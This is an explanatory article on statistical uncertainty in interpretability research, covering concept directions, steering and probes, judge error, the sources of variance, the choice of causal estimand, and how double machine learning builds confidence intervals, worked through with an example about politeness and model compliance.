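# Confidence intervals for concept effects in interpretability research

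## Concept effects and the sources of their uncertainty

A concept effect is the change in a model's output, or in a reader's response, when one concept changes and other specified factors stay fixed. Interpretability research studies how neural networks, especially language models, arrive at their outputs, and much of it concerns concepts such as politeness, deception or sentiment. A researcher changes one concept and records what happens to the model's answers. The result is usually a single number, such as an increase of eight percentage points in how often a model complies when a request is polite.

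The estimated effect comes from a finite experiment, and a second experiment run in the same way would give a somewhat different estimate. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that shows how much it might vary between such experiments. Interpretability papers often leave it out. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that researchers usually report only a point estimate for experiments on a model's internals. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, observe that researchers seldom report uncertainty estimates for circuits, the sub-networks they identify as responsible for a behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this habit with a clinical trial that reports effect sizes without intervals, which few readers would trust.

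Experiments often represent a concept using something learned from data, but the usual way to calculate a confidence interval treats what was learned as exact.

### Changing a concept inside a model

One example will serve throughout: does a "politeness" direction change how often a model complies with a request?

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, often of several thousand numbers, called the activation for that input at that layer. To find out how activations reflect politeness, a researcher collects pairs of requests that differ only in tone. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), a study of polite wording and its effect on language models, contains many suitable polite requests, such as "Could you please outline the key factors that contribute to economic inequality?" The plain version omits "Could you please". The researcher runs both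 versions through the model and stores the activation at one layer, for example at the last token (a word or a piece of one).

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property, here polite or plain, from these activations. In its commonest form it is a logistic regression. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, describe the exercise in statisticians' terms: fitting a linear probe resembles fitting a regression to test whether a linear boundary can separate the property. The fitted weights form a vector, and that vector points somewhere in activation space. A simpler recipe gives a vector too. Average the activations of the polite requests, average those of the plain ones, and subtract:

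d = mean(polite activations) − mean(plain activations)

The difference of means and the logistic probe each give a concept direction, a learned vector that stands for a concept, but the two directions can differ. Braun (2026) explains in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, while the logistic probe uses all the examples to find a direction that separates the groups well.

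Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, so that an activation h becomes h + αd, where α sets the strength. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) specifies each steering run by a layer, a vector of length one and an intensity, and measures intensity in units of the typical activation size so that strengths are comparable across layers and models. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) steered a personal-advice model along a direction for constructive disagreement. In situations that called for a challenge, the model gave one 16% of the time without steering and 23%, 28% and 39% at strengths 1, 2 and 3. They present these figures as exploratory and give no confidence intervals.

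Patching replaces an activation instead of adding to it. The researcher runs the polite request, saves the activation at one layer, then runs the plain request with the saved activation in the corresponding place. If the model now complies where it had refused, something in that activation contributed to the change. Patching carries over every difference between the two activations, whereas steering adds the same vector to every request.

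Researchers use these and related tools to support three kinds of claim that need separate treatment. Some claims concern effects estimated from existing text, such as whether models in a log of real conversations comply more with polite users when topic and length are equal. Others concern interventions inside the model, by steering or patching. The rest concern the accuracy of probes, and an accurate probe does not establish an effect on behaviour. Kumar and colleagues trained probes to predict which of three approaches a situation called for. The activations of their baseline model held information that its replies did not reflect. The probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rates for the three approaches) of 65.4%, while the replies matched the same targets only 30.8% of the time.

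### Estimand, standard error and coverage

Suppose a researcher tests the politeness direction on 400 requests. The model answers each request twice, once with the direction added and once without, and a second language model judges whether each answer is compliance or refusal. The model complies only with the direction added on 60 requests and only without it on 28. On the other 312, both answers get the same label. The estimated effect on the compliance rate is (60 − 28)/400, or 8 percentage points.

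The estimand is the population quantity that this figure is meant to approximate. Write Y(x, α) for 1 if the model complies with request x at steering strength α, and 0 if it refuses. The estimand is then

τ = E[Y(x, α) − Y(x, 0)],

where E denotes the average over all requests of the stated kind and over all answers the model might generate. Asiaee asks for exactly this sort of statement, with both the distribution of inputs and the distribution of interventions written down. The estimator is the rule that turns data into a guess at τ, in this case the mean of the 400 differences.

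The standard error measures how far the estimate would typically move from one repetition of the study to the next. Each request contributes a difference of −1, 0 or 1, and the standard deviation of these differences is about 0.46. Dividing this by the square root of 400, the number of requests, gives a standard error of 2.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from 3.5 to 12.5 points. A bootstrap gives nearly the same interval without the formula. It redraws 400 requests with replacement from the original 400, recomputes the effect, repeats this a few thousand times and keeps the middle 95% of the results.

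Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the estimand. It is a property of the procedure and cannot be determined from one interval. If a thousand teams each ran the study from the start, about 950 of their 95% intervals should contain τ. The meaning of coverage depends on which steps each team would redo.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had already set out standard errors for scores on language-model tests, including paired differences like the one above and a clustered version for questions that come in related groups. Twenty rewordings of one request form such a group, and they are closer to one independent draw than to twenty. The resampling unit is the item that a researcher treats as one independent draw.

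The same average can also estimate two different quantities. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Intervals for the population are wider because the benchmark's questions are then a sample from it.

### Where the randomness comes from

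A trained network has fixed weights, so the same input gives the same activation every time, apart from small numerical variation in the hardware. The randomness in an estimated concept effect therefore comes from outside the network.

| Source | What a repeated study would draw again | Does the spread across test requests reflect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | The 400 requests | Yes |
| Sampled outputs | The answers the model happens to generate | Yes, if each request gets fresh answers |
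| Training examples | The polite and plain pairs behind the direction | No |
| Training seed | The starting point, shuffling or data split used to fit a probe | No |
| Training labels | Decisions about which texts count as polite | No |
| Judge | The scoring model, its instructions and its errors | Only errors that are independent from answer to answer |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the law of total variance to separate the variance due to the choice of test prompts from the variance due to sampling outputs. The total variance is the variance of the expected score across prompts plus the average variance of the score on a single prompt. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same prompts, the sampling part was typically larger. Researchers can therefore gain precision by averaging several answers per prompt, but this doesn't remove the variance due to the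 choice of prompts. On small tests, sampling noise alone can be larger than the effect. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds across 20 runs of each of nine models on mathematics tests, so an eight-point effect from a single run on a test of that size would mean very little.

Braun tested how much concept directions depend on the choice of training examples, using 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each behaviour, Braun took 500 contrast pairs, drew 25 random subsets at each size, and measured the cosine similarity between each subset's direction and the direction from all 500. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For most behaviours it passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, though a cosine of 0.9 is still an angle of about 26 degrees.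 Two teams with entirely separate pairs would probably agree less well, because Braun's subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference direction. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure how much such a rotation changes compliance.

The choice of judge can contribute more uncertainty than any of the sources above. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) split the variance of a safety score into its sources, using 141 items and three judging models. Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement between judges over particular items added 16.7%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. Three judges are too few to estimate these percentages precisely, but when Messing dropped any one of them, the judge-related terms together still accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance.

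### What a learned component is for

Several of these sources act through a component that somebody fitted to data. What an error in that component does depends on its job.

In the log of real conversations, polite users may ask about homework more often than blunt users do, and models refuse few homework questions. A raw comparison would then attribute an effect of topic to politeness. To correct for this, the researcher might fit a function that predicts compliance from topic, length and whatever else needs to stay equal. This is called a nuisance function because the researcher must estimate it to reach the estimand but is not interested in the function itself. An error in it can leave some of the topic difference in the estimated effect. This can happen even when the function predicts well. As Maleki and colleagues point out, strong estimation performance does not imply valid uncertainty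 quantification, and the penalties that help flexible models predict well often introduce a bias too large to ignore. Double machine learning is designed to make the final estimate insensitive to small errors in the nuisance function.

Unlike a nuisance function, a concept direction defines what the experiment changes. Suppose that in the training pairs the polite versions are also longer. The direction then contains some length along with the politeness. Steering along it may give a precise estimate of the effect of that mixture, but that precision doesn't apply to the effect of politeness alone. Training a new direction changes the quantity being estimated, whereas an error in a nuisance function makes the estimate of a fixed quantity less accurate.

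The judge measures the outcome. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the judge by its sensitivity, the share of true positives it marks as positive, and its specificity, the share of true negatives it marks as negative. If the judge recognises 90% of real compliances and 80% of real refusals, whether or not the model is steered, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 0.9 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.7. A true effect of ten points then appears as seven. The error rates may also change under steering. If steering makes refusals more courteous and the judge mistakes courteous refusals for help, the study will find an effect on compliance even if there is none. Adding more test requests would narrow the interval around the wrong value. A sample of answers with human labels allows a correction, but that sample is finite, so the interval has to include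 its uncertainty as well.

The same vector can be used for steering or for measurement. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used an "impolite" direction, which concerns the model's own tone, for steering, and a separate language model scored the change in rudeness. Kumar and colleagues used an "impolite" direction to measure how far training had shifted different models' tone, by projecting the activations for the models' replies onto it. A researcher has to identify how a study uses the vector before interpreting the vector's error.

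### What an interval over test prompts omits

The interval from 3.5 to 12.5 points reflects variation from the draw of 400 requests and the sampling of answers. But all 400 differences used the same direction, so their spread does not reflect how the result would change with a different direction.

Suppose 100 pairs trained the direction, and that fresh sets of 100 pairs would give directions whose true effects vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the two sources are independent, their variances add:

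total variance = 0.46²/n + 0.03²/m,

where n is the number of test requests and m the number of independently trained directions over which the study averages. Here n is 400 and m is 1. The standard error rises from 2.3 to 3.8 points and the 95% interval now runs from about 0.6 to 15.4. The original interval, taken as a statement about politeness directions made this way, has coverage of roughly 77%.

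More test requests make that coverage worse. With 10,000 of them, the first term is almost zero, and the usual calculation gives an interval that extends less than one point to each side. The second term stays the same, so coverage drops to about 23%.

Messing found the same pattern in simulations and in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The coverage of ordinary 95% intervals fell as the number of items grew. In Messing's applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected intervals were roughly two to three times as wide. Those studies varied judges and prompts and involved no concept directions, so the figures show how large an omitted source of uncertainty can be but don't establish its size for steering.

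Whether a source of uncertainty belongs in the interval depends on the claim. If a company ships one particular steering vector and cares only about that vector, the 3 points are irrelevant and the narrow interval is right. But a paper that concludes that "politeness" raises compliance is making a claim that goes beyond one vector from one set of pairs. Similarly, Messing's intervals allow for new judges, so they are wider than necessary when the claim is about a fixed panel.

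At a minimum, an author can say which sources of uncertainty the interval includes, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends for judge-based scores. Kumar and colleagues report a probe accuracy of 65.4% with an interval of 62.8% to 68.3%, and they state that the interval holds the probe's predictions fixed and omits the uncertainty from refitting the probe and from the training seed. For a related yes-or-no task, they state that the interval also omits uncertainty from the judge. These intervals therefore describe new situations scored by the same fitted probes, and the accuracy of a newly trained probe could fall outside them more than 5% of the time.

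## Deciding which effect to estimate

Before computing a confidence interval, a researcher has to choose which effect to estimate. "The effect of politeness on compliance" can mean at least four things: the change in compliance when someone rewords the request, the change when the model loses its information about tone, the change when a researcher moves the activations along a politeness direction, or the slope of compliance on a politeness coordinate with the rest of the activation held fixed. These quantities can differ in size and even in sign for the same model and requests. Whether a study needs double machine learning (DML) depends on which one it targets and on who controls the concept.

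### Changing the concept in the text

Let C be 1 for a polite request and 0 for a plain one, and let Y be 1 if the model complies. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for explanation methods, use a quantity known as the causal concept effect. For politeness it is

τ_text = E[Y | do(C = 1)] − E[Y | do(C = 0)].

The "do" means setting the concept to that value while leaving the other causes of the text unchanged. The raw comparison E[Y | C = 1] − E[Y | C = 0] uses the requests as observed, so it also includes the effect of the homework questions that polite users tend to ask.

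Toker and colleagues generate their own texts to compute the first quantity. They specify a causal model of the concepts behind a text, such as a job applicant's education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes the text from a persona and a narrative template, with random sampling switched off. To change a concept, they set its new value, update any concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write a new text from the same persona and template. The effect for that case is the difference between a model's predictions for the two texts.

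Researchers who study real requests have no such generator. They edit the text, and edits tend to change more than one thing. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. They used GPT-4o to rewrite one attribute at a time, but it also corrected typos. In one test the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which ought to be irrelevant, and they had added typos to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6. Comparing those two would attribute a loss of two points to the vowel. Reber and colleagues instead had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to start with a vowel again, and compared the two rewrites. Both scored −5.6, so the difference was zero.

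Their method is valid if the side edits do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if the effect of the side edits on the score adds to the attribute's effect. The first condition fails, for example, if the rewriter explains a request more fully whenever it makes the request polite.

The effect also depends on which requests the researcher edits. With Y(1) for the outcome under the polite version and Y(0) for the outcome under the plain one, Reber and colleagues distinguish

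ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | C = 1] and ATU = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | C = 0],

the average effects among texts that already have the attribute and among texts that lack it. A study that adds "please" to blunt requests estimates the second. If blunt users ask more borderline questions, where courtesy could tip the answer, the second may be much larger than the first.

Even a perfect editor would have to decide what should accompany the concept. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, split a text into the attribute of interest and everything else, which can be called q. Their isolated effect is

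τ_iso = E[Y(1, q) − Y(0, q)],

where q follows the same distribution in both terms. In the natural effect, polite texts keep the q that usually goes with politeness and plain texts keep theirs. *Text-Transport* (2023) prefers the natural effect for attributes such as optimism, which nearly always occurs together with positive emotion, because the effect of one without the other is hard to interpret. A company that wants to know how its polite customers fare needs the natural effect. A researcher who asks whether the model responds to courtesy as such needs the isolated one.

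Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, raise a more basic difficulty. Any value of a concept can be worded in many ways, and if the model reacts to the wording, the concept has no single effect. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence. A researcher who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

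These flip rates count changes in both directions, whereas opposite changes cancel in τ_text. A flip rate near the paraphrase baseline therefore does not mean that the average effect is zero. Yang and colleagues found a clear gender bias in one direction on a different task, classifying occupations from biographies. For politeness, the practical solution is to use several polite wordings and define the effect as an average over a stated set of them.

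### Removing the concept from a representation

Automatic editing was much less reliable a few years ago. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, therefore left the text alone and altered the representation, meaning the vectors that a model computes from the text. They trained BERT, an early language model, to predict a control concept well while making the concept under study hard to predict. One classifier then used the ordinary representation φ(X) of a text X and another used the altered one, φ′(X). Their estimand, the textual representation-based average treatment effect, is

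TReATE = ‖E[p(φ(X))] − E[p(φ′(X))]‖₁,

where p is the vector of class probabilities and the bars add up the absolute differences over the classes. If there are two classes, compliance and refusal, a rise of ten percentage points in compliance counts as 0.2, because refusal falls by ten points too.

Feder and colleagues' estimator takes the absolute difference for each text and then averages, so increases on some texts cannot cancel decreases on others. Even two classifiers that differ only through the randomness of training would give a positive estimate, so a confidence interval above zero is weak evidence of an effect.

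Where they could build edited texts as a reference, the estimates were fairly close. The estimated effect of adjectives on sentiment predictions was 0.385, against 0.397 from deleting the adjectives. The estimated effect of gender on mood predictions was 0.125, with an interval from 0.110 to 0.140 that excludes the reference value of 0.086. They computed this interval from the spread across test examples, with the altered representation held fixed, so the miss could come from bias, variation between training runs, or both. Erasing gender without protecting other concepts gave a much worse estimate of 0.313.

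More recent results on erasure are also discouraging. Toker and colleagues tested LEACE, a method that removes linearly encoded information about a concept, on descriptions of disease symptoms. Its average error was 0.65, where 0 is perfect, while the best method, which matches similar texts, had an average error of 0.36. They used LEACE only on these data because erasing a symptom there has a clear meaning, which is that the patient doesn't have it. Erasing politeness has no such clear meaning, because a representation without information about tone corresponds to neither a polite request nor a plain one. Erasure can support the claim that a model's predictions depend on information about tone, but it is a poor substitute for rewording the request.

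### Moving the activations

The 400-request example estimates a steering effect, written τ_steer(α) below, for a stated direction, layer, strength and population of requests. Steering changes the activation but not the wording of the request, and the steered activation may be one that no actual request would produce. A steering effect of eight points therefore doesn't imply that polite users would see eight points more compliance.

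The population has to include the context in which the requests occur. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports an intervention meant to make a model answer questions as if they were factual. It worked roughly as expected with no preceding conversation, but had the opposite effect after a conversation about chakras. The effects were more consistent in a conversation about consciousness. If a politeness vector raised compliance by ten points in fresh conversations and lowered it by ten in long ones, the average effect over an even mix of the two would be zero. An interval around that average could have correct coverage and still mislead anyone who used the vector in only one setting.

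### A slope on a concept coordinate

*One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) defines an effect that researchers could estimate from existing text using DML. The paper is a proposal without experiments, so it offers no evidence on how often real concepts meet its conditions or how well its intervals cover the true effect.

The method starts from pairs like the polite and plain requests that train a steering direction, which Sood calls minimal pairs. Let Δh_j be the polite activation minus the plain one in pair j. With m pairs, the researcher forms the matrix

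S = (1/m) Σ_j Δh_j Δh_jᵀ

and keeps its top k eigenvectors, the directions along which the differences are largest. Sood suggests that k will usually be between 1 and 10. These eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix U and span the concept subspace. Any activation then splits into two parts,

h = Uz + r, with z = Uᵀh and r = h − Uz.

With k = 1, z is a single number that measures how far the activation lies along the politeness direction, and r is the part of the activation orthogonal to that direction. Steering from h to h + Uγ changes z to z + γ and leaves r unchanged at that layer, although later layers and the generated text may change in other ways.

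Concepts with orthogonal directions in activation space are not necessarily separate. Two concepts are causally separable if changing one does not affect the other, and *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains that such concepts correspond to roughly orthogonal directions under an appropriate inner product. Sood's split uses the ordinary inner product. If the directions for politeness and length are not orthogonal under it, a longer request can get a higher z without being any more polite.

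Sood therefore has the researcher run diagnostics before estimating any effect:

- Low rank: a few eigenvectors should account for most of the variation in the differences. This needs many more pairs than eigenvectors, since ten pairs always fit perfectly into ten dimensions.
- Stability: random halves of the pairs, and pairs from different domains, should give nearly the same subspace.
- Alignment: the polite version should score higher than the plain one along the leading direction, and larger gaps should go with larger differences in rated politeness.
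- Entanglement: movement in the subspace should have little correlation with changes in length, sentiment or topic, and should not predict other concepts.

There are three possible verdicts: a clean subspace, a noisy one that supports only exploratory estimates, or no subspace. In the last case, the researcher should not claim to have isolated the concept. Sood sets no numerical thresholds, so researchers should fix their own before seeing the effect estimate. Even if U passes, it still contains some error, which the interval must account for separately.

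If the subspace survives, the researcher computes z and r for each text in the data, such as the log of real conversations. Let W contain r and any recorded facts about the user and situation. The partially linear model is

Y = zᵀθ + g(W) + ε and z = m(W) + v,

where the errors ε and v average zero given the variables on the right-hand side of their equations. The slope θ is the estimand. The functions g and m are nuisance functions, and DML estimates them flexibly before relating what is left of Y to what is left of z. Sood gives four assumptions under which this slope has a causal meaning:

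- A1, ignorability: among texts with the same W, differences in z are as good as random.
- A2, local linearity: over the range of the data, a straight line in z plus a function of W approximates the average outcome well.
- A3, concept stability: the outcome responds to a small shift in z from steering much as it responds to naturally occurring differences in z.
- A4, overlap: z still varies among texts with the same W.

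How plausible A1 is depends on the outcome. Suppose the outcome is the model's next token and h contains the activations at every position of one layer. The model computes that token from h alone, so no hidden cause remains and A1 holds. But r is then so detailed that it may almost determine z, and then A4 fails. If h comes only from the last token, other positions can carry information that affects both z and the answer. If the outcome is a person's response, causes outside the text matter too. A3 looks doubtful as a general rule because the same intervention can have opposite effects in different conversations.

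Sood states that θ is a local effect that depends on the encoder and subspace, not the universal effect of a human concept. Its units depend on those of z, so slopes from two encoders are not directly comparable. Multiplying θ by the average gap in z between polite and plain versions would at least express the result in percentage points.

### Total and direct effects

The total effect of a concept includes everything that follows from changing it. A direct effect excludes whatever runs through variables that the researcher holds fixed. In Toker and colleagues' causal model of job-applicant data, for example, gender influences an applicant's rated quality only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. Its total effect on the rating is 0.369, measured as the sum of absolute changes in the class probabilities. Its direct effect would be zero if all the intermediate concepts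 were held fixed.

Holding r fixed has the same consequence. Suppose that polite wording raises z by 1 and also makes the user seem more trustworthy, which the model encodes in a part of r called t. Let the probability of compliance be

P = 0.04z + 0.05t + a constant,

and let polite wording raise t by 0.6. Rewording the request then raises compliance by 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.6, or 7 percentage points. A regression that holds r fixed gives 4 points. Both answers are correct, and an interval of 3 to 5 points for the second doesn't contradict the first. But an author who reports the 4 points as "the effect of being polite" has left out nearly half of it.

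Sood also warns that controlling for r can create bias if hidden causes affect both z and r. Suppose that a user's habit of formal writing, f, raises politeness and also gives the message a professional register, s, which is part of r. The account's standing, e, raises the register as well. It also raises compliance, through a system message that the researcher cannot see. Let f, e and a further influence v be independent with variance 1, and let

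z = f + v, s = f + e, Y = 0.04z + 0.06e + noise.

A regression of Y on z alone recovers the slope of 0.04, because z and e are unrelated. Adding s as a control reduces the slope to 0.02 by creating a correlation that is absent from the full data. Among messages with the same register, more polite ones tend to come from accounts of lower standing, since formal habits and good standing both produce that register.

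Leaving r out does not always solve the problem, because r is also a proxy for topic, length and other confounders. Sood recommends estimating the slope with and without r. A large difference between the two estimates means that the choice matters, but the researcher still needs an argument about how the texts were produced to determine whether the difference comes from confounding, a blocked path or this kind of induced correlation.

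### Randomise or adjust

Much of this difficulty disappears if the researcher controls the intervention. Let A be 1 for requests that a random draw assigns to steering and 0 for the others. The two groups are then alike on average in topic, length and everything else, so

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = τ_steer(α).

A difference in means estimates the effect without a nuisance model. With a language model, the researcher can usually also run every request both ways, as in the 400-request example. The learned direction needs no adjustment, but the researcher has to finalize it before looking at the test requests.

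Randomisation supports a causal comparison only between the things the researcher assigns. Suppose a researcher steers a model to write polite and blunt letters, then randomly assigns the letters to readers. Lin and colleagues point out that this removes confounding from outside the text. But the polite letters may also be longer or warmer, and the difference in means would then include the effects of length and warmth.

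Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, address this situation. They steer a model along one feature, measure how strongly the feature is present in each finished text, and ask for the effect of high rather than low intensity with the other content equal. If the other content q has the same distribution in both groups, they show that a difference in means is enough. Otherwise the researcher has to compare texts with the same q and average the differences:

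τ = E[ E[Y | high, q] − E[Y | low, q] ].

This requires that both intensities occur at each value of q. Nobody observes q directly, so Feldman and colleagues adjust for a text embedding after removing information about the feature from it. The resulting bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ bounds how much the other content still differs between the groups after adjustment and L bounds how strongly the outcome responds to that content.

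In simulations, this adjustment had much less bias than controlling for the full embedding. However, the simulated outcomes depended on the same processed embeddings that the adjustment uses, so the test favoured the method. Real readers may also react to content that the embeddings omit. The adjustment is needed here because the treatment is the measured intensity of the feature. A researcher who is content to estimate the effect of the steering setting, including any side changes it causes, can randomise that setting and compare the groups directly.

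In existing text, the writers chose the tone along with the topic and length, so estimating the isolated effect of tone requires adjusting for the other two. Double machine learning (DML) can be used for this adjustment. The table lists the main cases.

| Claim | What is varied | Who assigns it | What must be learned | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding this vector raises compliance | The activation, by αd | The researcher | The direction d, fixed before the test | Mean of paired differences |
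| Rewording requests politely raises compliance | The text | The researcher, through a rewriter | Nothing, if the rewriter changes only tone | Mean of paired differences; between two rewrites if there are side edits |
| Readers favour polite letters as people write them | Tone and whatever usually goes with it | Writers choose the tone; the researcher assigns letters to readers at random | A politeness classifier, unless people label the letters | Difference in means |
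| Readers favour politeness itself | Tone, at equal other content | Writers | How the other content predicts the outcome and the tone | Adjustment, for example DML |
| Compliance rises with z at fixed r | The coordinate z | The users who wrote the requests | The subspace U and two nuisance functions | DML, if the diagnostics support the subspace |
| Predictions depend on information about tone | The representation | The researcher | A representation without that information | Comparison of predictions, repeated over retrained representations |

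A researcher with a log of model conversations can often move from the fifth row to the second by rewording the logged requests and running them again, which avoids the assumptions about r. This requires access to the model and its full inputs. Adjustment is harder to avoid when the outcome is a human response that already happened, the model is no longer available, or no rewriter can change the concept without changing much else.

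## How double machine learning produces a confidence interval

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model it has retired complied more with polite users. Researchers can't rerun the requests, so they have to estimate the effect from a log of 10,000 of them. Double machine learning (DML) uses flexible prediction models to adjust for the other differences between polite and blunt messages, and still gives a confidence interval. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2018) sets out the general method. It uses an orthogonal score, which is an estimating formula whose average hardly changes when the prediction models are slightly wrong. It also uses cross-fitting, which means that the predictions for each request come from models trained only on other requests.

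In the partially linear model, now let Y be the degree of compliance, D the politeness of the request as a single number and W all the controls:

Y = θD + g(W) + ε, with E[ε | D, W] = 0,

D = m(W) + V, with E[V | W] = 0.

The estimand is again θ. The function g describes how compliance depends on the controls at a given level of politeness, and m(W) is the average politeness of requests with controls W. V is the part of a request's politeness that the controls do not predict. All the information about θ comes from V, because any difference in compliance that varies with m(W) could equally be due to the controls.

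### Two biases from a plugged-in function

The obvious approach is to train a model of g, subtract its predictions ĝ(W) from Y, and regress what is left on D:

θ̂ = Σ D(Y − ĝ(W)) / Σ D².

*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes regularisation bias from overfitting bias in estimates of this type.

Regularisation bias comes from the way flexible learners control their own variance. They pull their predictions towards something simple, such as the overall average. This usually improves prediction, but it leaves a systematic error g − ĝ. If separate data trained ĝ, the resulting bias in θ̂ is approximately

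E[m(W)(g(W) − ĝ(W))] / E[D²].

This average need not be zero. If homework questions are both more polite and easier to comply with, and the learner underestimates how much easier, the regression attributes the remaining difference to politeness.

For example, let W be a single topic score with mean 0 and variance 1, and let g(W) = 0.3W and m(W) = 0.5W. Let V have variance 0.75, so that D has variance 1. Let ε have a standard deviation of 0.4, and let θ be 0.04. If the learner shrinks g by a tenth, to 0.27W, the bias is 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015, and the estimates centre on 0.055 instead of 0.04. With 10,000 requests the standard error is 0.004. The bias is nearly four standard errors, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true slope only about 4% of the time.

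As the sample size n grows, the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that the error of a regularised learner typically shrinks more slowly. The bias therefore grows relative to the standard error. They show this in a simulation with a random forest, where the estimates were centred far from the true value even though the true g was a very smooth function of a few variables.

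Overfitting bias arises when the same requests train ĝ and enter the estimate, because a flexible learner reproduces some of the noise in its training outcomes. Karim (2026), in *Three routes to one answer*, measured this in a study of 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom received a heart catheter. The outcome model's root-mean-square error was 0.30 on the patients that trained it and 0.42 on patients it had not seen. The error was smaller on the training patients because the model had memorised noise in their outcomes, and a standard error computed from their residuals can also be too small.

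Karim and Fu (2026), in *When Sample-Splitting Choices Matter in TMLE and AIPW*, used the same cohort. When they added a random forest to a set of simpler prediction models, the standard error without cross-fitting fell from about 0.013 to 0.005. A reduction of that size would normally require nearly seven times as many patients. With cross-fitting, the standard error fell only slightly, to about 0.012.

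Even a very accurate learner can cause overfitting bias. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct a ĝ that equals the true g plus a small share of each training outcome's deviation from g. The share shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, so ĝ is a very accurate estimate of g. But the added share of Y includes some of the effect of D, so subtracting ĝ from Y removes that part of the effect. In their example, this bias too grows relative to the standard error as the sample grows.

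### The residual-on-residual score

The remedy for regularisation bias is to remove the predictable part of D as well as that of Y. Averaging the outcome equation among requests with the same W gives an identity that *Disentangled Double Machine Learning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) states explicitly:

E[Y | W] = θm(W) + g(W).

Call this function ℓ(W). Subtracting it from Y leaves

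Y − ℓ(W) = θ(D − m(W)) + ε.

So θ is the slope in a regression of one residual on the other. In ordinary linear regression this gives exactly the same coefficient as including W among the regressors, a result that Ahrens and colleagues cite as the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. DML replaces the linear predictions with flexible ones. The corresponding score is

ψ = (D − m(W)) · [Y − ℓ(W) − θ(D − m(W))],

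and the estimate is the value of θ at which its average over the data is zero.

To see what errors in the two functions do, replace ℓ with ℓ + ta and m with m + tb, where a and b are arbitrary functions of W and t is a small number. At the true θ the score becomes

(V − tb)(ε − ta + tθb).

Multiply this out and take the average. Every term in t contains either V or ε multiplied by a function of W, and both V and ε average zero at each value of W. Only the terms in t² remain:

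E[ψ] = t²(E[ab] − θE[b²]).

The derivative at t = 0 is therefore zero for every a and every b, which is what orthogonality means. If both functions are off by a tenth of their size, the score's average changes by something on the order of a hundredth. The plug-in regression's score, D(Y − g(W) − θD), is not orthogonal, because an error ta in g changes its average by −tE[m(W)a(W)], which is proportional to t.

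In the example, ℓ(W) = 0.04 × 0.5W + 0.3W = 0.32W. If the learners shrink both ℓ and m by a tenth, the bias is (0.0016 − 0.0001)/0.7525, or about 0.002, compared with 0.015 for the plug-in regression. The standard error rises slightly, to 0.0046, because the estimate uses only the three quarters of the variation in politeness that W does not predict. Coverage is about 93%.

### Why the outcome equation's g is the wrong function to subtract

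The function subtracted from Y has to be ℓ(W) = E[Y | W], not the g(W) of the outcome equation. This is easy to get wrong because some papers use one letter for both. Sood's proposal for slopes on a concept coordinate does so, and so do Xu, Ma and Xiang (2026), in *Analytical and Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for Double Machine Learning*. The written procedure of Xu and colleagues is correct, since they tell the researcher to model Y from the controls alone, and that gives an estimate of E[Y | W]. A reader who instead took g from the outcome equation would be using

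(D − m(W)) · [Y − g(W) − θ(D − m(W))].

With the true functions this equals V(θm(W) + ε), whose average is zero. The formula therefore looks valid. But an error tb in m changes its average by

−tθE[m(W)b(W)] − t²θE[b²],

and the first term is proportional to t. The score isn't orthogonal in m.

In the example, suppose m is 10% too small and the other function is exactly right. Subtracting ℓ makes the estimated slope 0.3% too small, while subtracting g makes it 3% too large. The error is proportional to θ, so testing the code only on data where politeness has no effect will not reveal it.

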